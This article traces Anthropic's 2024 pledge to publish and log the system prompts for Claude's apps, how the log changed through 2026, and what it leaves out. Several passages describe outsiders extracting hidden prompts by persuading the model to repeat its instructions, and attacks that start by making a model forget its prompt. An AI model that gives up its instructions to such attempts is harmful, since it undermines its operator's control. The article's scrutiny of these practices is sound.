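# Anthropic's 2024 pledge to publish and log Claude's system prompts

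## What a system prompt is and what Anthropic promised

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of language models available to the public through a chatbot of the same name. On 26 August 2024, the company began publishing the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps and promised to log changes to them. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's first message. The model reads it in every conversation, but the user normally never sees it. In 2024, most companies kept their system prompts private. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce*, they were regarded as trade secrets. OpenAI, the market leader, had not disclosed its own.

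### How a system prompt works

A language model writes by continuing a text. When someone types a question into the Claude app, the software puts the system prompt and the conversation so far in front of the question, then gives the model the combined text. The answer therefore depends on the system prompt and the earlier messages as well as the question.

Training adjusts the numerical weights inside the model over a vast number of examples, which takes a great deal of time and computing. The model then stays fixed until someone trains it again. Editing the prompt doesn't change the weights. Once an employee rewrites a sentence and the servers start sending the new version, every new conversation begins with different instructions. A chatbot can therefore behave differently from one day to the next even though the underlying model is the same. The instructions influence the model's behavior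 but don't guarantee it, because the model can misread or ignore a line, and users can sometimes get it to disregard one.

In a thread on X that Carrigan (2024) reproduced in *What makes Claude Claude?*, Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell gave two reasons for using system prompts. They supply "live" information such as the date, and they let the company "tweak behaviors until the next finetune" (a further round of training). The first prompts that Anthropic published contain examples of both. The one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a placeholder that the app fills with the current date, which a model cannot learn from training data that ends months earlier. It also includes the instruction "Claude avoids starting responses with the word 'Certainly' in any way." The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, took lines like this as hints of annoying habits in the underlying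 model that Anthropic had tried to correct. Retraining a model to remove a verbal habit is slow and may disrupt other behavior, while adding a sentence to the prompt takes little effort. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* later called such lines "hotfixes", a programmers' word for quick repairs to running software.

Anthropic can make such a fix long after releasing a model. In November 2025, it added a passage to the prompts of two models already in use, allowing Claude to "insist on kindness and dignity" from users who insult it (Willison, 2025).

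### From Askell's thread to Albert's announcement

Askell posted her thread in early March 2024, the week Claude 3 came out and almost six months before the pledge. She quoted the whole Claude 3 prompt, then only a few short paragraphs long, and explained it almost line by line. Some of her explanations disclosed faults in the model that nobody could have guessed from the prompt alone. Anthropic had found the model somewhat more likely to refuse tasks involving right-wing views than left-wing ones, even when both were within the range of ordinary political debate, so one line told Claude to help with views that many people hold. That line could push the model towards treating both sides as reasonable on questions outside the range of ordinary debate, so Anthropic wrote another line to counteract this.

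The prompt also instructed Claude not to mention its instructions unless they were relevant. Askell said this was to stop Claude from bringing up its prompt at every opportunity, not to keep the prompt secret: "we know it's trivial to extract the system prompt". She added that system prompts change a lot and that this one would probably not last long.

Willison (2024), in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*, was glad to see a company document its prompt "rather than treating it as a hidden implementation detail". Other readers looked to the wording to explain Claude's behavior. The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots* suggested that a phrase asking Claude to answer like a "highly informed individual" made it more likely to talk as if it were self-aware. This was an untested guess, but outsiders could make it only because they had the text. However,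 a social media thread would be out of date once the prompt was edited, and Askell had strongly implied that an edit was coming.

Complaints about Claude's quality led to the push for something more permanent. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reported wide agreement with an August 2024 Reddit post claiming that Claude "absolutely got dumbed down recently". The poster said that Claude quickly forgot tasks and struggled with basic coding, and had cancelled a subscription over it. Users had made similar complaints in April, which Anthropic had also denied. Alex Albert, the company's head of developer relations, replied that an initial investigation showed no widespread problem and that "we've made no changes to the 3.5 Sonnet model or inference pipeline" (the systems that run the model). In the same statement, quoted by Willison (2024), Albert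 acknowledged that users would "appreciate more transparency as to when changes, if any, are made".

This denial covered the model and the machinery that runs it but did not mention the system prompt, so Anthropic could have rewritten the prompt that month and Albert's statement would still have been true. Publishing the prompts addressed that possibility. The earliest entries are dated 12 July and the next one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is from September, so if the log is complete, Anthropic did not edit that prompt during the weeks when users were complaining.

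A prompt log can rule out only one cause of worse answers, a change to the prompt. On 21 August, Anthropic temporarily moved free users to the smaller Claude 3 Haiku during a service fault, according to the copy of its notice in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2024). Free users could well have found Claude duller that day although no prompt had changed, but this would not explain a paying subscriber's trouble. Complaints that a model has got worse are sometimes justified, though Willison, in an exchange with Alex Bradbury about the Reddit complaints, called the belief that models get weaker a "superstition". When users complained again a year later, Anthropic confirmed that three infrastructure faults had lowered the quality of Claude's answers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported. A prompt log would not have shown any of those faults.

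### What the announcement covers

Albert announced the log on X on 26 August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* reproduced his post. Albert wrote that Anthropic had "added a new system prompts release notes section to our docs" and was "going to log changes we make to the default system prompts" on Claude.ai and its mobile apps. He added that the system prompt "does not affect the API."

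Logging a change means recording it after it happens, so a promise to log changes does not guarantee advance notice. Taken literally, it does not require publishing the full text either, since a note that Anthropic had shortened the section on images would count as logging. In practice, Anthropic went further and published each prompt in full, with a date.

"Default" is the hardest word to define. In software, it usually means what people get if they don't change the settings. But the Claude apps assemble the text given to the model from several pieces, and Albert did not specify whether "default" covered all of that text or only the part that every conversation shares.

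The pledge covers the website and mobile apps, where the general public used Claude. It does not cover the API, through which developers call Claude from their own software, because those developers write their own instructions. The published text is therefore evidence about Anthropic's consumer product, but it is little help in understanding how the same model behaves elsewhere. The prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, directs the model to respond as if it could not recognise faces, which made Willison wonder whether the model might handle faces better through the API.

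The announcement omits several things that later became important. Albert set no deadline, so an entry could appear one day after the edit it records, or two months after. Albert also did not offer reasons for changes, although Askell had given them for nearly every line in March. The announcement does not mention tool descriptions, which reach the model along with the system prompt and explain what a tool such as web search does and how to call it. It does not mention experiments either. Software companies often try a new version on a fraction of their users first, and it is unclear whether a prompt that one user in twenty receives would be a "default" one. Finally, Albert named two places that set the scope as of August 2024, but did not address products that Anthropic had yet to launch, such as its coding tool Claude Code.

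"We're going to" is also a fairly light commitment, with no term and nobody appointed to check it. Reporters made it sound firmer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts, winning praise for transparency* said Anthropic had "committed to doing so going forward", and Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* (2024) said it had "pledged" to make the details available. Anthropic does not seem to have objected to either description, and "pledge" is a fair word for a public statement of what a company will do, though this statement was very short.

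### The first three prompts

The new section opened with prompts for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all dated 12 July 2024. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the documentation page that held the log, still carried them in 2026. The prompt for Haiku, the smallest and fastest of the three, has seven sentences, which cover who Claude is, the date, when its knowledge ends, how long its answers should be, what it can help with, how to format code, and when not to mention this information. The Opus prompt has fourteen sentences. The prompt for Sonnet, then the most capable model, is several times longer than that, with separate blocks for images and for facts about the Claude 3 models.

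The Opus prompt is the March text from Askell's thread with a few additions, including a statement that Claude cannot open links and an instruction to warn users when it may have invented details about something obscure. Anthropic must have made those additions between March and July, but the log begins in July and has no entry for them. The political lines that Askell had explained are unchanged in the Opus prompt, but Anthropic shortened them in the Sonnet prompt. Claude is still to help people express widely held views, but Anthropic replaced the follow-up discussion of broader perspectives and the sentence about stereotyping with an instruction to present information on controversial topics "without claiming to be presenting objective facts". The page gives no reasons for the changes, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic had trained the old faults out of the newer model or had changed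 its mind.

The Sonnet prompt also tells Claude to work through mathematical problems step by step, to decline tasks without apologising, and to remind users to double-check the books and papers it cites. It describes Claude as "very smart and intellectually curious". In a TechCrunch report quoted at length in Slashdot's *Anthropic Publishes the 'System Prompts' That Make Claude Tick*, Kyle Wiggers compared the prompts to the character sheet an actor might write for a stage play. Wiggers and SiliconANGLE both mistakenly attributed the "very smart" description and the rule about faces to Claude 3 Opus, but in the published prompts both passages appear only in Sonnet's.

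### Reception and two readings of the pledge

Most of the coverage was favorable. Wiggers called the changelogs the first of their kind from a major AI vendor and saw them as an attempt to pressure competitors to do the same. In ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*, Alastair Paterson, head of the data protection firm Harmonic Security, similarly said that Anthropic wanted to look more open than OpenAI and Google, and had probably judged the publicity to be worth any added risk. SiliconANGLE said Albert had given no reason for the move, but Albert had told users who were complaining that it was because they wanted to know when things changed. The two motives are compatible, and acting on the competitive one required little sacrifice, since Askell said outsiders could already extract the text.

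Some in the industry feared that attackers would study the prompts for weak points. Vincenzo Ciancaglini of the security company Trend Micro told ITPro that the text might help with some attacks, but that many others don't depend on it and often start by getting the model to forget its system prompt. Shaked Reiner of CyberArk Labs argued that "attackers will inevitably get their hands on system prompts," so ordinary users are the ones who gain from publication. Peter van der Putten, of Leiden University and the software company Pegasystems, welcomed the step on ethical grounds and warned against overestimating either the risk or the importance of the prompt. VentureBeat, quoted in ETCentric's *Anthropic Publishes Claude Prompts, Sharing How AI ‘Thinks’* (2024), similarly cautioned that the prompts open the "black box" of a model only as far as the rules its maker has written for it.

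The first complaint about the release came within about a week, when Mohammed Sahli, a researcher, pointed out that the published text left out the instructions for Artifacts, a feature that opens a window beside the chat for running code. VentureBeat's *Anthropic to release system prompts for Artifacts* described the release as incomplete. Whether it was incomplete depends on which of two possible readings of Albert's promise is correct.

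On the narrow reading, the pledge covers the general prompt and its dated revisions, including the instructions on behaviour, tone and products. On the wide reading, it covers everything Anthropic gives the model by default in the apps, including tool descriptions, feature blocks and reminders. The software adds feature blocks when a feature such as web search or memory is on. Anthropic inserts reminders during a conversation when, for example, an automatic classifier flags a message.

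The narrow reading fits what Anthropic put on the page that day. It also fits the page's later wording, which refers to "core" system prompts where Albert had written "default". The background to the pledge supports the wide reading. People who suspected that Claude had been changed without notice wanted to know when it changed, and an edit to a feature block can alter an answer as much as an edit to the general prompt.

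Anthropic's reply about Artifacts leaned towards the wide reading. The company explained that Artifacts had not been available to all users when it published the prompts, rather than saying that instructions for a feature were never part of the default prompt. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that Anthropic would give further details of its prompts within weeks and would cover Artifacts, though this was less than a promise to publish the text.

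## How changes were logged from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's log gives the date and full text of each core system prompt under the model's name. Anthropic posts a prompt when it releases a model. If it later revises the prompt, it adds the new version above the old one, which stays in the log.

The page for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), has three entries, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The title is in Indonesian because Anthropic translates the headings of its documentation, though not the prompts. Each entry is several thousand words long, and the page does not describe how they differ. The October text adds instructions on dosing children's medicines, a request for plain writing without stock phrases, and a rule that Claude treat politicians of every side with the same effort and tone. The November text adds a paragraph on helping people decide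 how to vote, which says Claude may name a candidate who fits a person's views but may not fill out the ballot. The US midterm elections fell between the October and November revisions and may or may not have prompted the changes. Anthropic's *Release notes*, a separate page that lists new features of the apps by date, mentions neither revision.

Anthropic has sometimes marked changes. In October 2025, the introduction to its log ended with "Updates between versions are bolded." The page for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026), still has a similar notice, but the marks are unreliable. They can't show deletions. In the January 2026 entry, they mostly surround new product names, and three corrected typos are unmarked. The entry for 19 November 2025 has no marks, although Anthropic had rewritten much of the prompt and added a section on legal and financial advice.

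### From one page to an index

For two years, Anthropic published all the prompts on a single page that grew longer with each model. On 2 September 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reported that Anthropic had replaced that page with an index and a separate page for each model. Stored copies of the separate pages date from 1 September, so the change had happened by then. The new index omits the notice about bolded updates and mentions only that "some models have multiple dated entries on their pages."

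The new arrangement makes it easier to track changes to one model but harder to see everything that changed on a given day. Willison found it convenient because adding a short suffix to a page's URL returns the prompt as plain text, which a program can easily compare with an earlier version.

### Models and entries

Many of the dates in the table below come from jsynowiec's *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts*, an analysis of 26 revisions up to April 2026. An AI agent wrote the analysis, and jsynowiec warns that they have not verified most of its findings. Its timeline covers only major changes, so the table may omit some smaller revisions. "Not established" means that evidence is missing, so Anthropic may still have published something.

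| Model | Released | First log entry | Later entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12 July 2024 (late) | None known |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | **No entry** | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 12 July 2024 (late) | 9 Sept and 22 Oct 2024, perhaps others |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Announced 22 Oct 2024 | 22 Oct 2024 | None known |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 24 Feb 2025 | None known |
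| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 31 July and 5 Aug 2025 |
| Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Not established |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2025 | None, but the text changed (see below) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sept 2025 | 29 Sept 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 and 18 Jan 2026 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 Oct 2025 | 15 Oct 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 and 18 Jan 2026 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 | 18 Jan 2026 |
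| Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 5 Feb 2026 | Not established |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 Feb 2026 | 17 Feb 2026 | Not established |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 30 Oct and 9 Nov 2026, perhaps others |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 28 May 2026 | Not established |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | None by 1 Sept 2026 |
| Sonnet 5 | By 24 July 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 Oct and 9 Nov 2026 |
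| Fable 5.1 | By 2 Sept 2026 | By 2 Sept 2026 | Not established |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | By 30 Oct 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Fable 5.2 | By 9 Nov 2026 | Not established | Not established |

The late entries all belong to models already in use when Anthropic made its pledge. Claude 3 Sonnet is the only model in the table known to lack an entry, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had replaced it before the log began. From October 2024 onwards, every first entry with a known date matches the day Anthropic released or announced the model.

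Anthropic dates the log entries itself, so an entry dated on launch day could have gone up a week later. The first entries are dated more than six weeks before they were published. For later entries, outside commentary limits how long any delay could have been. Willison quoted the Opus 4.5 prompt on the day the model came out. The Claude 4 prompts were public within three days of that launch, when *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) discussed them. No entry for a model launched after the pledge is known to have come late.

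Anthropic often revises several prompts at once. It revised at least three on 18 January 2026, and it revised the Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 prompts together in both October and November. Opus 4.7 was an old model by then. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) describes it as remaining available "for people who prefer it". So Anthropic logs at least some changes to models it has already replaced.

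### Catching an unlogged change

Anthropic could make the log inaccurate by altering an old entry without changing its date, or by altering the live prompt without adding an entry.

Comparing stored copies of Anthropic's pages shows that it altered at least two existing entries. In a copy of the log from 27 October 2025, the prompts for Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have no section called "evenhandedness". A copy of the Opus 4.1 page from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), has a six-paragraph section with that name, which tells Claude to present the best case for positions it disagrees with, add opposing views, and be cautious about sharing political opinions. The page still has only one entry, and it is still dated 5 August 2025. Anthropic also added the section to the 15 October 2025 entry for Haiku 4.5, but not to the last entry for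 the older Opus 4, in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4* (2025).

Anthropic may have added these rules to the live prompts after October 2025 and pasted them into existing entries, in which case a substantial change to Claude's political instructions got no log entry of its own. Alternatively, the live prompts may have contained the rules from the start, and Anthropic later corrected an incomplete log. The Opus 4.1 entry would then have been wrong for at least nearly three months. A reliable extracted prompt (a copy that an outsider gets from the running product) from September or October 2025 could settle which explanation is right. Meanwhile, the altered entry can mislead readers. jsynowiec's timeline lists Opus 4.1 as gaining the section in August 2025, a date that the October copy makes doubtful.

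In a smaller change, some web addresses in the same entries lost a folder name between the two copies, most likely because Anthropic reorganized its documentation and replaced old links automatically. Even so, the older texts are not exact records of what the model received. Other comparisons show no differences. For example, the sections on products, refusals, tone and user wellbeing in the 24 July entry for Opus 5 are the same in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), stored on 1 September, and in a copy from 1 December.

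Outsiders need dated, extracted prompts to detect changes to the live prompt. They usually get these by persuading the model to repeat its instructions, and can then compare each one with the log entry in force that day. The online thread *Claude Fable 5's system prompt leaked*, saved the day after that model's release, contains an extracted description of Anthropic's products that matches the 9 June entry.

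A similar extract from late August would be more useful. On 1 September, the only entry for Fable 5 in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) still listed Opus 4.8 among the newest models, more than five weeks after Opus 5 came out. It also didn't mention that Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July because of US export controls, although the Opus 5 prompt included a notice about this, which Willison (2026) quoted. Either Anthropic didn't change the Fable 5 prompt all summer or it did so without logging the change. The first is quite possible, since Anthropic's January prompt for Haiku 4.5 warns Claude that product details may have changed "since this prompt was last edited".

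A mismatch between an extract and the log could have causes other than an unlogged edit. The model may misquote its instructions, or the user may have turned on a feature that adds text. Since late November 2026, Anthropic has also acknowledged that some chats use unpublished versions of the core prompt. A convincing case would need several independent extracts that agree and differ from the log entry in force. No such case has been documented for Claude, but unlogged edits may still have occurred. Outsiders have the most reason to extract a prompt when a model is new, so they could easily miss an edit made months later.

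### Willison's Git history

Comparing prompts of several thousand words by eye is tedious, and Anthropic offers no tool for it. In April 2026, *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) described a way to automate the work with Git, the software programmers use to track changes to code. Git stores successive versions of a file as dated "commits" and can show what was added and removed between any two. Willison had Claude Code split the log into files for each model and model family, then turn the successive prompts into commits, with commit dates set to match the log. Readers could then look up the revision that introduced a particular sentence.

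Willison first used this history in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had greatly expanded the child safety rules and allowed Claude to decline to give one-word answers to contested questions. It had also dropped an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison presumed this was because the new model no longer overused them. The instruction returned three months later in the first prompt for Opus 5, so if he was right, the improvement didn't last. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) followed several such rules through four Opus models and also found that training removes the need for some of them, but other habits return.

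In September, Willison had Fable 5.1 build a better version and published it as a public repository. A program checks Anthropic's pages once a day, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, writes short summaries of the changes. Luna was cheap, but Willison chose it mainly out of distrust of Claude as a judge of its own instructions, since text from Claude's system prompt might influence its opinions. Luna is instructed to include only the most interesting changes and skip routine ones, such as new model names.

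The repository relies on Anthropic's dates and on the log as it stood in 2026, so it cannot recover wording that Anthropic had already overwritten. Daily checks can catch later changes soon after they happen.

### An example: Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

The most noticeable addition in Willison's diff of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is a long section on copyright. Claude may not reproduce song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, however short. This includes a chorus, a melody written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time and presents as their own song. After refusing a request, Claude must also refuse narrower versions of it for the rest of the conversation. Songs and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date, not the user's claim.

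The same section forbids drawing known characters. Claude has no specialist image generator, but it can write code that produces a picture. Changing a character's pose or colors doesn't make the drawing acceptable, and Claude is supposed to judge the request by what the finished picture would show. In Anthropic's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognizes the video game character Sonic, declines in one sentence, and draws a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent Fable 5.1 the same request and got almost the same answer, including the axolotl, which is good evidence that the published passage was in the live prompt.

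Other changes attracted less attention. Anthropic rewrote its guidance on illegal drugs and added three outside websites with safety information. Willison searched the earlier prompts and found that it had not done this before. Anthropic also removed rules that told Claude not to thank people merely for reaching out and not to encourage them to keep talking. Breunig, working from an extracted prompt, noticed the same deletion and wondered whether the rules had made conversations end abruptly or had reduced use of the product. Nothing in the log supports one guess over the other.

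A diff within one model family can also make an instruction look newer than it is. The instructions to keep answers brief and to avoid the word "honestly" count as additions in Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had already added both to the Opus 5 prompt in July.

The copyright section appeared within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of song lyrics. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence, but he was inferring from the timing, and the diff doesn't include a reason for the change. New models come with new prompts anyway, and the new rule covers what Claude writes rather than the training data that Willison says the lawsuit is about.

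The later log entries also weaken the inference somewhat. Anthropic revised the prompts for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 on 30 October and 9 November, but neither model's published prompt gained the ban on lyrics. If the lawsuit prompted the ban, Anthropic had much the same reason to restrict those models, although unpublished instructions may already do so. For the ban on drawing characters, Willison guessed instead that Fable may have become good enough at drawing with code for copyright to matter. That would better explain why the rule appears in the prompt for Fable 5.1 and not in the other two.

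## What the published prompts leave out

Anthropic acknowledges that it publishes only one of several versions of the core system prompt. In a copy of the log's index page stored on 29 November 2026, Anthropic says the version it publishes for current models is "used in some chats with web search turned off". It does not publish the versions for the remaining chats, which include every chat with search on.

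The page's introduction on 27 October lacked this statement. Anthropic probably added it between the dates of the two copies, a period in which it also released Fable 5.2. However, the copies come from slightly different web addresses, so the new wording may have appeared at one address before the other. Anthropic doesn't date or explain the change on the page. It also rewrote other parts of the introduction, which now lists desktop apps alongside the website and mobile apps.

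### Other versions of the core prompt

The word "some" in Anthropic's statement means that turning off web search does not guarantee a user the published version. Anthropic does not explain what else decides which version a chat gets. It could be the subscription, the app, another feature or an experiment. Anthropic also does not give the share of chats that use the published version. If web search is on by default, most people may never get that version.

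Anthropic was publishing a search-off version well before it added the statement. Its Fable 5 prompt dated 9 June tells Claude to suggest "enabling web search" when someone needs newer information, which would make no sense if search were already on.

Unofficial copies give some idea of how the prompts used with web search differ from the published ones. The published Fable 5 prompt tells Claude it has no access to Anthropic's product documentation. The text extracted in *Claude Fable 5's system prompt leaked* has the same list of models but tells Claude to search the documentation. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt*, an unofficial copy from a chat with web search on, opens with a rule labeled "search_first" that the published version lacks. The label suggests that Claude is supposed to search before answering.

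The published prompt for the next Fable model may contain text left over from a version written for use with search turned on. In Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), one paragraph allows Claude to search a set of web pages about Claude Tag, a product for the workplace chat service Slack, but the next paragraph repeats that Claude has no access to documentation.

Anthropic has published parallel versions of a system prompt before. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Sonnet 3.5* (2024) has two prompts dated 22 November 2024, one for text-only chats and one for chats with text and images.

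### Feature blocks and tool descriptions

The published Fable prompts list six features that people can turn on or off: web search, deep research, code execution with file creation, Artifacts, searching past chats, and memory. Each can add its own instructions and tool descriptions. A tool description typically gives the tool's name, when to use it, and the details the model must supply, such as a search phrase. To use the tool, the model writes a request with those details, and the app carries it out and adds the result to the conversation.

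The core prompt sometimes depends on this unpublished text. In the April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic told Claude to check with a tool called tool_search before claiming that it lacked a capability. The log does not describe that tool.

In May 2025, just after the launch of Claude 4, Willison called the missing tool descriptions a "big" disappointment and wrote that the published prompt was "not the full story". An extracted copy contained 6,471 tokens (words or parts of words) of instructions for web search alone. They required Claude to make at least five tool calls if a user asked for a "deep dive" and limited it to one short quotation from its sources per answer. They also barred it from apologizing for or admitting to copyright infringement, even if a user accused it. The instructions for Artifacts were also unpublished, almost nine months after a spokesperson had promised more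 details about them. Willison urged Anthropic to publish its tool prompts and hoped other companies would do the same.

Tool instructions also made up nearly 80% of a 16,739-word extracted prompt that Breunig analyzed in 2025. The description of Google Drive search alone ran to more than 1,700 words. Breunig compared the extracted prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found that Anthropic had changed when Claude should search. Claude 3.7 was told to offer a search if one might help, while Claude 4 was told to search immediately when a question depended on recent information. Many users would have noticed that change, but the log doesn't show it because it omits the search instructions.

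The tool descriptions were still missing in April 2026, when Willison listed 23 tools as Opus 4.7 reported them, including tools for weather, sports data, maps and recipes. Two others, recommend_claude_apps and suggest_connectors, seem to be for recommending Anthropic's apps and connections to other services. The published prompt mentions neither, so it has no rule on when Claude should make such recommendations. Willison wrote that tool descriptions are arguably more important than the published prompt for people who want to get the most out of the app.

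Some unpublished instructions affect privacy. Breunig compared extracted prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found that Anthropic had rewritten the rules on which financial details are too sensitive for Claude to store in memory. The older list covered income, net worth, balances, debts, credit scores and financial hardship. The newer one adds invoices for a person's own work and the amount saved so far towards a goal. It also explicitly allows Claude to store rent and loan payments, budgets, savings goals and the name of someone's bank. Breunig guessed that such cases had come up often enough for Anthropic to need a more detailed rule.

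Breunig also found a change to the search rules. Fable 5 had guidelines for how many tool calls to make, from one for a single fact to between five and ten for deeper research. Fable 5.1 is told to make as many as it needs for a good answer. Breunig thought Claude might have followed the old numbers too literally. Neither this edit nor the one to the memory rules appears in the published prompts.

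### Reminders

Anthropic publishes the names of its reminders but not their wording. The Fable 5 prompt lists six: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. It describes only the last, which Anthropic attaches to a user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions in a long chat. The names of most of the others suggest their subjects, but not what they tell Claude to do or what triggers them.

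In the prompt, Anthropic states that it will never send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions or asks Claude to act against its values. A reminder can still make Claude more cautious mid-conversation, and the user may not know why. The same six reminder names appear in the prompts for Opus 4.7 in April, Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic could have rewritten all six reminders in that time without changing the log.

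### The rule about ending conversations

The published Fable 5 prompt lets Claude use a tool called end_conversation to end a chat with an abusive user after one warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt has no such rule. It tells Claude to stay helpful and keep its self-respect. The wording is close to that of the April prompt for Opus 4.7, whose passage on abuse doesn't mention the tool either.

Willison concluded from the diff that Anthropic was no longer encouraging Claude to end such chats. The automatic summary in his Git repository similarly described the new passage as replacing the old procedure. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, the model described detailed rules for it. The tool could be used at the user's request, after confirming that the user understood this would end the chat permanently, or as a last resort against persistent abuse, after several attempts to redirect the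 conversation and a clear warning. The model attributed these rules to a separate block that the app adds after the core prompt.

If this is right, the diff showed a deletion although Claude still had the rule. Anthropic may have moved the text from the core prompt to an unpublished block, or the block may already have existed in June, in which case Anthropic only removed a duplicate. The procedure may also have changed, since the published rule required one warning but did not require Claude to try redirection first. The log doesn't show which of these happened.

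A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence by itself. Models can misquote their instructions or invent them, and Fable 5.1 could have learned about the tool from its training data. Willison had also named the tool in his question. The claim that unpublished blocks exist has better support, because the extracts Breunig compared contain memory and search sections that the published text lacks. Those extracts don't confirm the content of the rule on ending conversations.

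An old rule can look new when its text moves from unpublished instructions into the published prompt. The extracted search instructions that Willison quoted in May 2025 already banned song lyrics "in ANY form", as the published Fable 5.1 prompt later did. They also had a similar example, in which a parent wants a verse of "Let It Go" for a daughter's birthday party and Claude offers an original poem instead. Anthropic may have dropped that ban during the following 15 months. If it did not, the September rule only extended the ban to chats without web search, which further weakens the theory that a lawsuit by music publishers prompted the rule.

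### How much text is missing

The most widely reported figures come from comparing the published prompts with much longer extracted ones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) that Anthropic published about 27,000 characters for Fable 5.1, while the extracted text had about 275,000. The longer text included memory rules, search and copyright rules, guides to Artifacts and computer use, and technical definitions of 46 tools.

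The gap was wider for Fable 5.2. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) reported 31,881 published characters against 953,659 extracted ones, or about 3%. It divided the extracted text as follows:

| Part of the extracted Fable 5.2 text | Approximate characters |
|---|---|
| Behavior, memory and safety rules | 196,000 |
| Definitions of 128 tools | 330,000 |
| Manuals for 44 "skills" (particular kinds of task) | 428,000 |

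The definition of a single tool, for Artifacts, had 37,794 characters, which is more than the whole published prompt.

The 3% figure is a misleading measure of how much of its chat app's prompt Anthropic withholds. The extracted text reportedly involved Claude Code, a separate product with its own instructions, and the model may not receive all 44 manuals in every conversation. The text in the first row of the table is closer to what Anthropic publishes, and the published prompt is about a sixth as long as that text. Even this comparison is rough, because some of those rules may apply only to Claude Code.

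凤凰网 also put the extracted text for Fable 5 at about 120,000 characters in June, so the unpublished part seems to have grown much faster than the published part. But the length of an extract depends on the product and the features in use, and nobody has shown that these were the same for all three models. Length is also a poor guide to importance. Tool definitions are long because they list every setting, while the change to Claude's memory rules took only a few lines.

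### Claude Code and Cowork

Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, a product for office work such as writing reports. Willison regretted this in September 2026. Leaving them out does not break the 2024 pledge, which Tech.co reported covered only the website and mobile apps.

Two weeks after Willison's complaint, the boundary became less clear. On 16 September, Anthropic announced that Cowork and the ordinary chat were "merging into one Claude", starting with Pro and Max subscribers. Willison expected it to take some work to find out what this meant in practice. People can now give Claude a long task in the app that the pledge covers, and it keeps working after they close their laptops. The index page doesn't specify whether the published prompt applies to such a task. Anthropic could be meeting its pledge for quick questions while leaving the instructions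 for longer work in the same app unpublished.

### Arguments for and against fuller publication

The simplest defense of the omissions is that Anthropic never promised to publish this text. Albert's announcement covered "default" system prompts, and the German overview of Anthropic's release notes, *Versionshinweise*, uses the equivalent word. On the narrow reading of the pledge, a block for an optional feature isn't part of the default prompt. This argument works well for a Google Drive connection that most people never set up, but less well for tools that everyone has, or for web search if that is on by default.

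Anthropic is known to have given only one reason for an omission. In 2024, it said it had left out Artifacts because the feature wasn't yet available to all users. That reason stops applying once everyone has the feature. The November 2026 statement describes what is missing without explaining why.

Length is another plausible reason for the omissions, and there may be others, though Anthropic does not appear to have offered them. Few people would read several hundred thousand characters of mostly technical text. But programs can compare long texts easily, and readers who want only the core prompt could ignore the rest.

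There may also be no single full prompt to publish, because the text depends on which features are on and Anthropic may revise each block separately. A complete log of every combination would be unmanageable. Anthropic could instead publish each block once, with its own date, although outsiders would still need to know when the app uses it. xAI's repository of Grok prompts also has gaps, which suggests that keeping a public collection complete is difficult.

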